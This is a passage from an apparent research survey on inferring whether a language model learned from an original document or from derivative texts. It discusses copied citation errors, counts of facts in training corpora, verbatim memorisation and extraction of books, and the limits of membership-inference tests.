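Single errors recur much more often than the other kind, although D/T should be similar for both in citations of the same paper if copying caused all the repeats. Laemmli's paper had about 224,000 citations at one count. For a paper cited that often, Simkin and Roychowdhury's model predicts only about 12 misprints for each distinct one, even with universal copying, but the single errors average 48. Luck may explain part of the gap, since a misprint that appears early has longer to spread, but many citers or databases probably made the same simple mistake independently.

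An arbitrary mistake can still have many possible sources. An editorial changed the title of a well-known paper to "An introduction to the file drawer problem". According to Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard*, 21 other papers repeated the altered title exactly. Anyone who uses that title now almost certainly copied it, but could have copied it from any of these papers.

### Mistakes that travel together

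Two mistakes with a ratio of 7 each multiply the odds by 49 only if they are independent. Suppose S puts the broken hanger on the west side and also says that the western footpath gave way first. A model that puts the hanger on the west, whether or not it learned this from S, will probably also say that the western footpath gave way first. If models that make one mistake always make both, the ratio for the pair is still 0.7/0.1 = 7.

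Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a set of linked mistakes that Hoerman and Nowicke found in the sociology of science. Two sociologists, Cole and Cole, had quoted a passage from a book by the philosopher Ortega and introduced three distortions. Of seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the passage, six repeated all three. Six writers are very unlikely to have made the same three changes independently, so the distortions are strong evidence that these writers did not take the quotation from Ortega's book. The distortions don't help determine whether a writer used Cole and Cole or one of the later papers, because anyone who copies the distorted quotation copies all three at once.

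Liang and Zhong calculate that a particular wrong digit in both the volume and the page has a probability of 1/27 × 1/27, or 1 in 729, and conclude that if two papers share a double error, one must have copied from the other. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two errors are independent, but they may not be. Simkin and Roychowdhury suspect that some citers took a wrong page number from the neighbouring entry in a reference list, and those citers could have taken the wrong volume too. Thirteen of the Lowry citations shared one double error because the same author or group had reused it from 1999 to 2007.

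Language models have made the inference less reliable for recent papers. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 AI-generated false references in NeurIPS 2025 papers, which found several errors in each reference. *GhostCite* (2026) points out that models produce such references systematically. Two authors who use the same model might therefore print the same pair of errors without having seen each other's work.

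### From citers to models

D/T has no direct counterpart for a language model. In the copying model, each citer takes a reference from one place, either the original or another paper, so the share of citers who used each is well defined. A language model's answer reflects adjustments from many documents. If the model outputs 34 in 78 of 100 attempts, the attempts are all samples from one model rather than independent pieces of evidence, and the result doesn't mean that 78% of the model's knowledge came from S.

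The method could still be useful for the documents in an open training corpus, because people wrote many of them much as scientists write reference lists. If 300 websites all give the same wrong number of recommendations, 34, few of their authors can have consulted the commission's report, R. An investigator could learn from this how the websites got their information, but not how much each one affected the model.

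The likelihood ratio carries over to language models more easily, because it depends only on the probability of the mistake with and without S in the training data. Researchers can estimate both probabilities by training small models with and without S and counting how often each group answers 34, although the rates may be different in a larger model. They can't run a similar experiment to measure how often physicists independently misprint a page number.

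Even a very high ratio would show only that S, or something derived from it, contributed to the answer, not that R was absent from the training data. Suppose a model trained on S alone answers 34 with probability 0.7, and a model trained on both S and R does so with probability 0.6, because copies of S far outnumber copies of R. The likelihood ratio between these two possibilities is 0.7/0.6, or about 1.2, so the answer hardly helps to decide between them. The Princeton post makes the same point about scientists, who can copy a reference and also read the paper.

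Mindwise describes a paper, "The art of writing a scientific article", that nobody can have read because the publisher Elsevier invented it as an example for its guide to authors. It has about 400 citations. The bridge report does exist, so repeating S's mistake can't rule out the report as a source.

A mistake in R itself would not prove that the model learned it from R either. Mindwise gives the example of a 1986 statistics book by Oakes, which describes an experiment with two groups of 20 people and gives its degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the size of the groups, as 18 instead of 38. Four later publications reproduced the passage almost word for word, including the error. A model that gives 18 could equally have learned it from Oakes or from any of the four later publications.

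## What does the frequency of a fact in the training data show?

A correct answer contains no copied mistake to trace, but if the training corpus is open, researchers can count the documents that might have taught the model the answer. Models do better on facts with higher counts, though the counts don't show whether a model learned from an original or from texts about it.

### How the counting works

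Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for these studies in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They took short factual questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and ran an entity linker over both the questions and the training corpora. This program finds names in a text and matches each one to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

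A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The researchers checked one document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions and found that 33% contained the answer and another 27% had some relevant information. A count of 100 may therefore include only about 33 documents that state the fact. They also dropped every question with a count of zero, assuming that the linker had failed, so the study provides little evidence about facts missing from the corpus.

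Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant training documents. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when the training data contained about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained about 10,000. The trend was similar for smaller models, another model family and the other set of questions. Harder questions about rare facts don't explain the trend, since people who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions about the rarest facts.

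The number of documents that mentioned only Dante, or only Florence, was a poorer guide to accuracy, and no longer predicted it among questions with fewer than five relevant documents. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found a similar difference inside models. It scored how well a simple linear formula captured a model's link between two entities, such as a country and its currency. The score had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of joint mentions, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 for mentions of each entity.

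To test whether the documents caused the accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a corpus of web pages. They then chose 100 questions from each band of relevant-document counts, deleted all the documents relevant to those questions and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions with few, so accuracy had little room to fall. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, but the comparison covered only the questions whose documents had been deleted, so it is good evidence that the documents mattered as a group. Because the experiment deleted original documents together with their derivatives, it can't show which of them the model needed.

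The study also found that, on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant training documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extending that line suggests that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy on these questions (the paper's introduction mentions 10^15). But the line describes only one family of models trained on the same text, and later models seem to have done much better with rare facts.

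### Rare facts in recent models

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that precedes it in the article, typically about 100 words. It counted as recalled if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it without the passage. Two of the questions were reversed (for example, "Who was born in this city?" instead of "Where was this person born?").

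GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without step-by-step reasoning and 11–12% with it. Rarity affected recall far more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts in the first group but only 63.3% in the second. Page views only roughly approximate training counts. The storage figures could also be somewhat high, because a long passage may help a model guess.

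Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, got a much bleaker result with 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. They asked five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters each question eight times in Arabic and eight times in English, and called a fact unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right. Depending on the model and language, 67–93% of the facts were unknown. Even among the most popular tenth, at least 58% were unknown. Within one model family, moving from 12 to 31 billion parameters raised the share of facts known in Arabic from 6.5% to 12.9%.

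The two results may be compatible. The open models were probably smaller than GPT-5, and the Arabic facts more obscure. Aijaz and colleagues also gave the models no introductory passage. For 91–98% of unknown facts, the right answer never appeared in eight attempts. Aijaz and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack the knowledge, but Calderon and colleagues' test might have uncovered some of it.

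Either way, the Arabic results are another reason not to treat a wrong answer as a sign that a document was missing from the corpus. Wikipedia is a standard training source, so all five models had probably trained on many of these articles, yet they failed on most of the facts. The form of the question also matters. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model trained on plain statements of some facts could supply none of them when the request took the form of a list. The score on the same test rose to 74% when a fifth of the other facts in training also appeared in five forms of request, none of them a list. A model trained on the bridge report, R, might therefore fail to name the inspector only because its training data contained few questions of that kind.

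### Is there a minimum frequency?

Some facts may be too rare for a model to learn at all. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mix of invented biographies and ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing about the people when biographies made up 30% of its training text, but recalled about 80% of the details when biographies made up 40%. Below the threshold, more training hardly helped. A model with 70 million parameters still scored close to zero after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

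Their explanation is that a model has limited room and fills it with whatever reduces its prediction errors most. Suppose a fact makes up a share f of the training text. Each bit of storage spent on the fact then lowers the average error by f. Spent on general web text, the same bit lowers it by roughly A·α·M^(−(α+1)), where M is the model's capacity and A and α are constants that describe how errors on web text fall as models grow. The fact is worth storing only if

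f > A·α·M^(−(α+1)).

The threshold therefore falls as models get larger. The measured exponent was 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

Whether a fact passes the threshold depends on its share of the corpus, so a fact that appears in 300 documents may be above the threshold in a small corpus and below it in a large one. Gu and colleagues found that throwing away half of a collection of real Wikipedia biographies let a model learn four times as many facts, because each remaining biography came up twice as often.

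Sharp thresholds may be less common with ordinary text, where facts vary in difficulty. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) inserted 2,048 invented facts into training text at chosen rates. Accuracy rose gradually, roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. But if thresholds do exist, they make it harder to predict what a large model would do by training small ones with and without R. A small model could fail to learn the inspector's name in both cases, while a large one learns it from R.

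### Copies and rewordings

A fact that appears 1,000 times in the training data may come from 1,000 copies of one text or from 1,000 different texts, and models don't learn equally well from both. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) kept the amount of Wikipedia text in training fixed but used fewer distinct passages and repeated them more. The model's predictions of other Wikipedia text became clearly worse once each passage appeared more than twice. Mathematical text could be repeated four times with little harm.

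Studies disagree about whether paraphrases help a model learn a fact. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies, adding paraphrases raised recall from 9.7% to 96.6%, whereas a 2024 study led by Hoyeon Chang found that they made learning worse. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, think that training batch size explains the difference. A model trained repeatedly on identical text in small batches starts to overfit, learning the wording at the expense of the content, and paraphrases prevent this. Large batches contain enough other text to prevent overfitting without paraphrases.

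Changing the format seems to help more reliably. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) presented the same invented events as news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. Models learned the facts better from these than from bare lists. Gu and colleagues found that very compact statements also work well when added to full biographies, but they did not use the statements alone.

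Seeing a fact in one language does surprisingly little to help a model answer questions about it in another. Gaber and colleagues estimated that one exposure to a fact in the other language was worth only 0.9% of an exposure in the language of the question for a small English–Arabic model, and 5.9% for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) describes the same failure to combine evidence for other pairs of formats, such as two programming languages. If half the documents about the bridge were in German, counting all the documents together would overstate how much evidence the model could use to answer a question in English.

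Lee and colleagues' main experiment comes closest to comparing primary with derivative documents. They collected 36 recent texts that the open model OLMo 2 had not trained on: 12 computer science papers, 12 American court opinions and 12 medical case reports. They had a language model rewrite each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They then continued training OLMo 2 on different mixtures of these texts, each with the same total amount of relevant text. The table gives the results for the version with 7 billion parameters, under training conditions close to the original ones.

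| Training text | Facts, multiple choice | Facts, exact words | Inferences, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of it | 34.3% | −16.30 | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | −10.00 | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | −10.33 | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and derivatives | 40.3% | −9.56 | 49.2% |
| Derivatives only | 42.3% | −11.99 | 50.9% |

The "exact words" column gives the log-probability of a sentence's correct ending, so numbers closer to zero are better. Models trained only on derivatives did best on multiple-choice questions about the facts, even though the researchers drew those questions from sentences in the originals. These models did worse than the other trained models at supplying the original's exact words.

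A good score on the contents of a document is therefore no sign that a model trained on the document itself. These derivatives were unusually complete, though, because a model wrote them from the whole original. A short summary like S leaves out most of the original. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with human-written derivatives for only two documents, and found that in larger models, adding them had a similar benefit.

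### Popularity raises everything at once

Even a perfect count would not show whether a model learned about a famous work from copies of it or from other text that quotes, summarises or argues about it, because more famous works tend to have more of both. The same problem affects any correlation between how well models remember novels and how many copies are on the web.

Comparing models with different training corpora doesn't help much, because a fact that is common in one corpus is usually common in the others. For the TriviaQA questions, Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the counts in five corpora, although different groups had collected the corpora in different ways.

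Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, looked for cases where two corpora differ in how often they contain a text. He counted exact copies of 747 sentences from the middle of six well-known books in the corpora of two open model families, then checked whether the family with more copies of a sentence predicted it better. Comparing the families on the same sentence should largely cancel out the effects of its style and difficulty. Within each book, the correlation was only −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters, which is in the expected direction but explains less than 1% of the variation. Between the six books it was −0.94, but that could be simply because one family predicts Melville's prose better than the other does.

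Only twelve famous lines, mostly opening lines and well-known quotations, showed a clear sign of exposure. They had a median of about 1,200 copies and were much more common than the other sentences in both corpora, so the effect of the copies could not be separated from the effect of fame. Twelve lines is a small sample, and larger models may show traces of exposure at lower counts.

How well a model recalls a text also depends on the model's size. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, assumes that books such as *Alice in Wonderland* are in nearly every large corpus, and estimates a model's parameter count from how well it predicts the next words in them. The estimates fitted 19 open models well. If one model predicts the text of a famous book better than another does, the most likely reason may be that it is larger.

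### How to separate originals from derivatives

A better test would compare details that are equally frequent overall but come from different kinds of document. Suppose an open corpus contains 40 copies of the bridge report and 400 derivative documents. The inspector's name is in all 40 copies and nowhere else. A nickname for the bridge, which journalists invented after the inquiry, is also in 40 documents, all of them derivatives. A model that had never trained on the report could still know the nickname, but it should get the inspector's name right only by a lucky guess.

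One pair of details proves little, so the test needs many pairs, matched for the kind of answer and for how easy it is to guess. Gaber and colleagues' method for two languages offers a template. They estimated the separate value of exposures in each language by regression, and the same equation would work for two types of document:

accuracy(f) = a + b_O · N_O(f) + b_D · N_D(f) + error.

Here N_O(f) and N_D(f) are the numbers of copies of the original and of derivatives that contain fact f, and b_O and b_D are the gains in accuracy from one more document of each type. Every full copy of R contains every detail in R, so N_O is the same for all those details. The regression therefore needs many works with different numbers of copies. For a closed model, an investigator could use counts from an open corpus. If the closed model had not trained on the originals, b_O should be close to zero.

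No published study appears to have split counts this way for a natural training corpus. Lee and colleagues controlled the type of document, but they added the texts themselves and did not test details found in only one type.

This comparison would be hard to do well for several reasons. Entity linking is too crude to establish that a detail appears only in the original, and a single paraphrase elsewhere would spoil the comparison. Better tools exist. *LMEnt* (2025), a system for tracking mentions of entities in training text, found at least 20 more correct passages than string search for 40% of moderately common entities. Details that nobody has repeated may also be unusually dull or obscure, and a model might fail on them because of that. Finally, 40 derivatives usually word a fact in 40 different ways, while 40 copies of a report all use the same wording, so derivatives could look more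 valuable even for a model that had trained on both. Researchers would first have to measure the advantage of varied wording on models whose training text they know.

The hardest condition to meet is having enough copies of the original. A model is unlikely to learn a detail from an original that appears only once or twice, but a work with thousands of copies is famous, and someone has probably discussed almost everything in it. Invented documents avoid this problem. *FictionalQA* already describes the same events in five styles, so researchers could treat one style as the original, remove some facts from it and other facts from the remaining styles, and choose how often each appears in the training data.

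## Can knowledge of exact wording show that a model saw the original?

A summary repeats its source's facts but seldom its sentences. If a model can reproduce whole sentences of the bridge report, R, it seems more likely to have trained on R than on the encyclopedia article, S. Researchers have tested models' memory for wording by asking them to fill in a missing name, by asking them to pick the true passage from among paraphrases, and by measuring the probability they assign to the next 50 tokens. A model can pass any of these tests if it has seen the passage only where other texts quote it, so the choice of passage matters a lot.

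### Filling in a missing name

*Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. The researchers took 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens from each book, each containing one character's name and no other names, and replaced the name with a blank. The prompt told the model that it had seen the passage in training and must supply the name even if unsure. A book's score is the share of its 100 names that the model got right. Someone who always answered "Mary" would have scored 0.6%. One of the researchers tried the task using only the passages and got every name wrong.

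GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% on the first Harry Potter novel and 57% on *1984*, but far lower on most other books.

| Group of books | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Classics published before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Horror | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Action and spy novels | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| Mystery and crime | 2.9% | 1.4% |
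| Romance | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Pulitzer prize nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

To see whether copies on the web explained the differences, the researchers took a ten-word string from each of ten random passages per book and counted exact matches in Google, Bing and two large training corpora, C4 and the Pile. For books published before 1928, GPT-4's score had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.84 with the number of matches. For later books, which are mostly still in copyright, the correlation was 0.21 to 0.41.

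Some of the matches for copyrighted books came from sites that host full texts, such as archive.org, but others came from Goodreads, where readers post quotations, and from study guides such as LitCharts. The researchers had chosen the passages at random, so the matches show that even unremarkable sentences from a well-known novel are often online as excerpts. Chang and colleagues suspect that a book's popularity explains both the matches and the score.

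BERT, an older Google model, provided a small check on the method. It scored close to zero on every book except *Fifty Shades of Grey*, where it got 13%. That novel turned out to be in one of BERT's training corpora, which its creators had described as free books by unpublished authors.

Even so, a name is a fact as well as a piece of wording. Suppose a sentence in R reads "Inspector [blank] first noticed the crack in the hanger". A model that learned the inspector's name from a newspaper story could fill the blank without having seen the sentence. With a novel, a model may only need to recognise the book and know who the main character is, and it could learn both from a study guide. Famous names also turn up as wrong answers. On books held out for this comparison, GPT-4's wrong answers were about four times as likely to be names typical of its best-remembered books as names typical of its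 least-remembered ones.

Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, showed that a model can recognise a book from wording it has never seen. They machine-translated passages from 20 English novels into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, after searching for published translations and finding none. GPT-4o still named the book and its author for 69.4% of the new translations, and filled in 6.3% of the masked names. It may have remembered the English text and matched the translation to it, so the result doesn't show that a summary would have been enough. But because the model could identify books from new translations, the test doesn't measure memory for a particular sequence of words. Word order also mattered little for recognising a book, since shuffling the words of published translations lowered accuracy by only 7%.

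### Picking the true passage among paraphrases

*DE-COP* (Duarte and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test in which content doesn't help the model identify the original. The investigator shows the model a passage from a book and three paraphrases of it, then asks which one is word for word from the book. All four options contain the same names and facts, so a model trained only on summaries of the book would have to guess from style.

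Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, applied DE-COP to 34 technical books published by O'Reilly Media. Chapters one and four of each book, and the first 1,500 characters of every other chapter, are free online, and the rest is behind a paywall. This design comes close to separating originals from derivatives. A model trained only on the free previews should recognise them better than the paywalled text.

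They divided the books into 13,962 passages of about 120 words and had another company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the paraphrases. Models tend to choose options in certain positions in a list, so they asked the tested model each question 24 times, once for every possible order of the four options. A passage's guess rate is the share of correct choices, and a book's score is the average guess rate of its passages.

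A high score alone is weak evidence that a model saw the original. GPT-4o chose the real passage 78% of the time even for books published after its training data ended, when random choice would give 25%. It can evidently tell human prose from machine paraphrase. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo chose correctly only 31% of the time on books it could not have seen. The researchers therefore compared books published before the cutoff with books published after it, using AUROC (or AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen book from the first group scores higher than one from the second. A value of 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish the groups, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

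GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.82 on paywalled text and 0.64 on free text. These figures are the share of book pairs, one from before the cutoff and one from after it, in which the older book scored higher, not the share of correct answers. There were 19 older books and 5 newer ones, which makes 95 pairs, and on paywalled text the older book scored higher in about 78 of them. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 0.60 to 0.96 for paywalled text and 0.36 to 0.93 for free text. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smaller GPT-4o Mini were near chance on paywalled text, at 0.54 and 0.56.

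GPT-4o's better recognition of the paywalled text (0.82, against 0.64 for the free text) is weak evidence that it trained on the books themselves, because the free text mostly introduces chapters and so differs in kind from the paywalled text. When the researchers compared the last free passage in each chapter with the first paywalled one after it, the paywalled text no longer scored higher (0.74, against 0.80 for the free text). In the latest version of the study, they treat the comparison of free and paywalled text as a secondary result and rely on the comparison of older and newer books within the paywalled text.

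That comparison held up better, since shuffling the labels of the books produced an AUROC as high as 0.82 in only 1.4% of trials, and two other paraphrasing models gave similar results on a smaller sample. Parts of two of the five "unseen" books were available before the cutoff, through a programme that publishes draft chapters early. If GPT-4o trained on those drafts, the true separation is larger than the measured one. But with three to five books on one side of the comparison, a few unusual titles could change the result considerably. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three researchers, is also the publisher's chief executive, and the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work.

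OpenAI could have got the books from LibGen, a pirate library that held all of those tested, and some text may have come from quotations or from passages that users typed into ChatGPT. Whether a copy was pirated matters for whether OpenAI got around the paywall, but not for whether the model saw the original, because a pirated copy contains the same text. An investigator does need to rule out quotations, and could do so by searching the web for each passage and checking whether the model also recognises those that nobody has quoted.

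### Measuring the next 50 tokens

Choosing from four options is much easier than producing a passage from memory. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how readily models do the latter. They moved a window of 100 tokens through a book, ten characters at a time. At each stop, the first 50 tokens served as the prompt, and they calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. Writing x₁ to x₁₀₀ for the tokens, this is

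p = P(x₅₁ | x₁…x₅₀) × P(x₅₂ | x₁…x₅₁) × … × P(x₁₀₀ | x₁…x₉₉).

With open weights, one pass through the model gives all 50 probabilities, so there is no need to generate text thousands of times to find a match.

Because p is the product of 50 token probabilities, it is usually tiny. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would produce the whole continuation about 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which takes an average of about 87% per token. To check that chance could not produce such values, they tested books published in 2025, after the models were trained. In one of them, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, Llama 3.1 70B (an open-weight model from Meta) gave the copyright notice a high probability. Each of the roughly 62,000 other passages had a probability less than a trillionth of the threshold.

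The main experiments covered 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have used. The table shows how much of two novels lies in continuations that a model would generate with at least the given probability. All three models in the table had trained on both novels.

| Model | Book | p ≥ 1% | p ≥ 10% | p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
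| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

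Most models had memorised very little of most books, but there were exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but nearly all of *1984*. Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D", it generated a near-exact copy of the whole first Harry Potter novel. Commercial models can also reproduce whole books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two entire copyrighted books, almost word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

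Failing to extract a book from a model is poor evidence that the book was absent from its training data. Llama had trained on *Sandman Slim* but could reproduce almost none of it. The result also depends on the length of the prompt. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Tests that require an exact match can also miss memorised text that the model reproduces with small errors. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which the exact continuation had a probability of zero, but versions within five edits of it had a combined probability of 86%.

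Even successful extraction does not prove that a model saw the original book, as Cooper and colleagues found when they tested Phi-4. Microsoft trained this model on synthetic data, licensed websites and public-domain books, but not on whole copyrighted books. Extraction should therefore have failed on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a 2017 book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It failed on nearly all of the book, but four passages passed the threshold. One was a list of page numbers left over from a file conversion. The other three were quotations from a speech by Malcolm X, the King James Bible and Barack Obama's address to the 2004 Democratic convention.

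Phi-4 also reproduced passages that did originate in the books. The researchers traced every extracted passage by hand to multiple online sources. Each one extracted from *Beloved* appeared several times on Goodreads or similar sites. For each Harry Potter passage, they stopped looking after finding three web pages that contained it. They could also extract most of the passages from all the other models they tested, which again suggests that the text is common on the web.

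Phi-4 thus serves as a control for the argument from wording, because it could reproduce sentences from a book without having trained on the book. Cooper and colleagues therefore infer from an extractable passage only that the passage was in the training data. They don't infer that the whole book was, or claim to know which document the passage came from. They apply the same limits to Llama, even though its developers used Books3, because the sentences may also have reached the model from other collections.

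### Text that no training document contains

Extracting a passage from a model does not straightforwardly show that the passage was in its training corpus. Developers usually count a text as part of the corpus if some document in it shares a run of n consecutive tokens with the text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested what happens when a text is absent by that definition.

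They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and collected about 150,000 sequences of 50 tokens whose second half the model reproduced exactly when given the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. When they instead removed any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the retrained model still completed about 1%.

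None of these completions required great inventiveness. For every surviving sequence that the researchers looked up, the corpus contained near-copies that the filter had missed. Under the strictest filter, most of the surviving sequences were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. Successful completion of a distinctive passage is therefore still good evidence that the model trained on something very close to it, but not that it trained on an exact copy.

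In a second set of experiments, which bears more directly on quotation, the researchers took recent texts of about 1,000 characters and fine-tuned models (that is, trained finished models further) on up to 2,000 altered versions of each. When half the tokens in each version were replaced with random ones, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to recite the original. The random tokens fell in different places in different versions, so together the versions preserved the whole text. The models did much worse when each version contained only one excerpt, surrounded by random tokens. Although the excerpts overlapped, the models mostly failed to join excerpts of 25 tokens, and only some succeeded with excerpts of 100 tokens.

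So a model that has seen a text only in scattered quotations may know each quotation but be unable to continue from one to the next. But random padding is a poor imitation of a book review. The largest model in these experiments also had only 9 billion parameters. Larger models generally reconstructed the texts better, so current commercial models may be able to join excerpts that these could not.

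A model also remembers a passage better when it has seen near-copies of it. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted artificial sequences of 100 tokens in books and fine-tuned a small model on those books. Each sequence appeared ten times, once in its original form and nine times with some tokens replaced. They then used a membership test to try to distinguish the originals from similar sequences that the model had never seen.

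| What the model trained on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| The original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One copy of the original | 0.59 |

Replacing four tokens hardly weakened the memory, and even versions with about a third of their tokens changed added something to it. Shilov and colleagues call this a mosaic memory because the model builds it from overlapping fragments. Counting only exact copies can therefore miss text that contributed to the memory. In the Pile, almost 30% of duplicated sequences also had a near-copy differing by at most four tokens, and 10% had as many near-copies as exact copies. If forty newspapers quote the same paragraph of R with small cuts and misprints, a search for the exact paragraph may find few of them, even though all forty help the model memorize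 it.

### How reliable is membership inference?

These results add to a wider dispute about membership inference. Many published tests looked successful because researchers took the members from before a model's training cutoff and the non-members from after it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* describes how Das and colleagues exposed this flaw. On several benchmarks, simple classifiers outperformed the best membership tests without using the model, because the two groups of texts differed in date or style.

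Near-copies cause trouble even when the comparison is fair. Liu and colleagues (2026), whose experiment on news articles varied exact copies and near-copies independently, express the problem as a formula. Let π be the share of absent texts that have near-copies in the corpus. The real false positive rate is then

(1 − π) × (rate without near-copies) + π × (rate with near-copies).

The measured rate of positive results was 1% for absent texts without near-copies in the corpus and 99.7% for absent texts with them. If only a tenth of absent texts have near-copies, the overall rate for absent texts rises from 1% to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 11%. For a text with near-copies, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 1 instead of about 62.

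Removing duplicates from the corpus doesn't solve this. After a standard pass deleted documents at least 80% similar to another, the remaining near-copies still triggered false positives more than 90% of the time in a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5%. The exact text did leave a trace beyond that of its near-copies. On Wikipedia passages, a test could detect this trace almost perfectly, but only after the researchers had trained comparison models with the near-copies present. An outsider can't do the same for a commercial model, so the test can reliably detect only that the model trained on the text or on something very close to it.

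A text that appears only once in the training data is hard to detect. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* reran an official training stage of OLMo 2 with one document, chosen at random, added from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The resulting model could be compared with one trained on the same data in the same order, except for the added documents, which is a better comparison than any outsider would have. Even so, the AUC for documents seen once was 0.77, and a test with a 1% false positive rate across all subjects detected only 3.8% of them. Setting a separate threshold for each subject and refining the score raised this to 31.4%. Tests that used no comparison model performed close to chance.

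Training on related texts can also make it look as if a model saw the original. In the same experiment, the log-probability of scientific papers that the researchers had never inserted rose by 0.042 per token, presumably because the model had trained on similar papers. Inserting a paper raised its log-probability by a further 0.023 per token on average.

Training on a collection is easier to detect than training on a single document. With a close comparison model, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect it 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. With only the model's publicly released earlier checkpoint for comparison, 87 pairs were needed. A publisher with hundreds of reports might therefore be able to show that a model had trained on its catalogue, provided it also had similar reports that the model could not have seen. The commission of inquiry, with one report, could not use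 this method. After the model was adapted for use as an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

### Which passages are diagnostic?

A passage is evidence that the model saw R only if the model could hardly have learned it anywhere else. Fifty tokens of ordinary prose are enough to rule out chance, but a quotation can easily be that long. Longer passages are better evidence because fewer texts quote them in full and because small models had difficulty joining excerpts.

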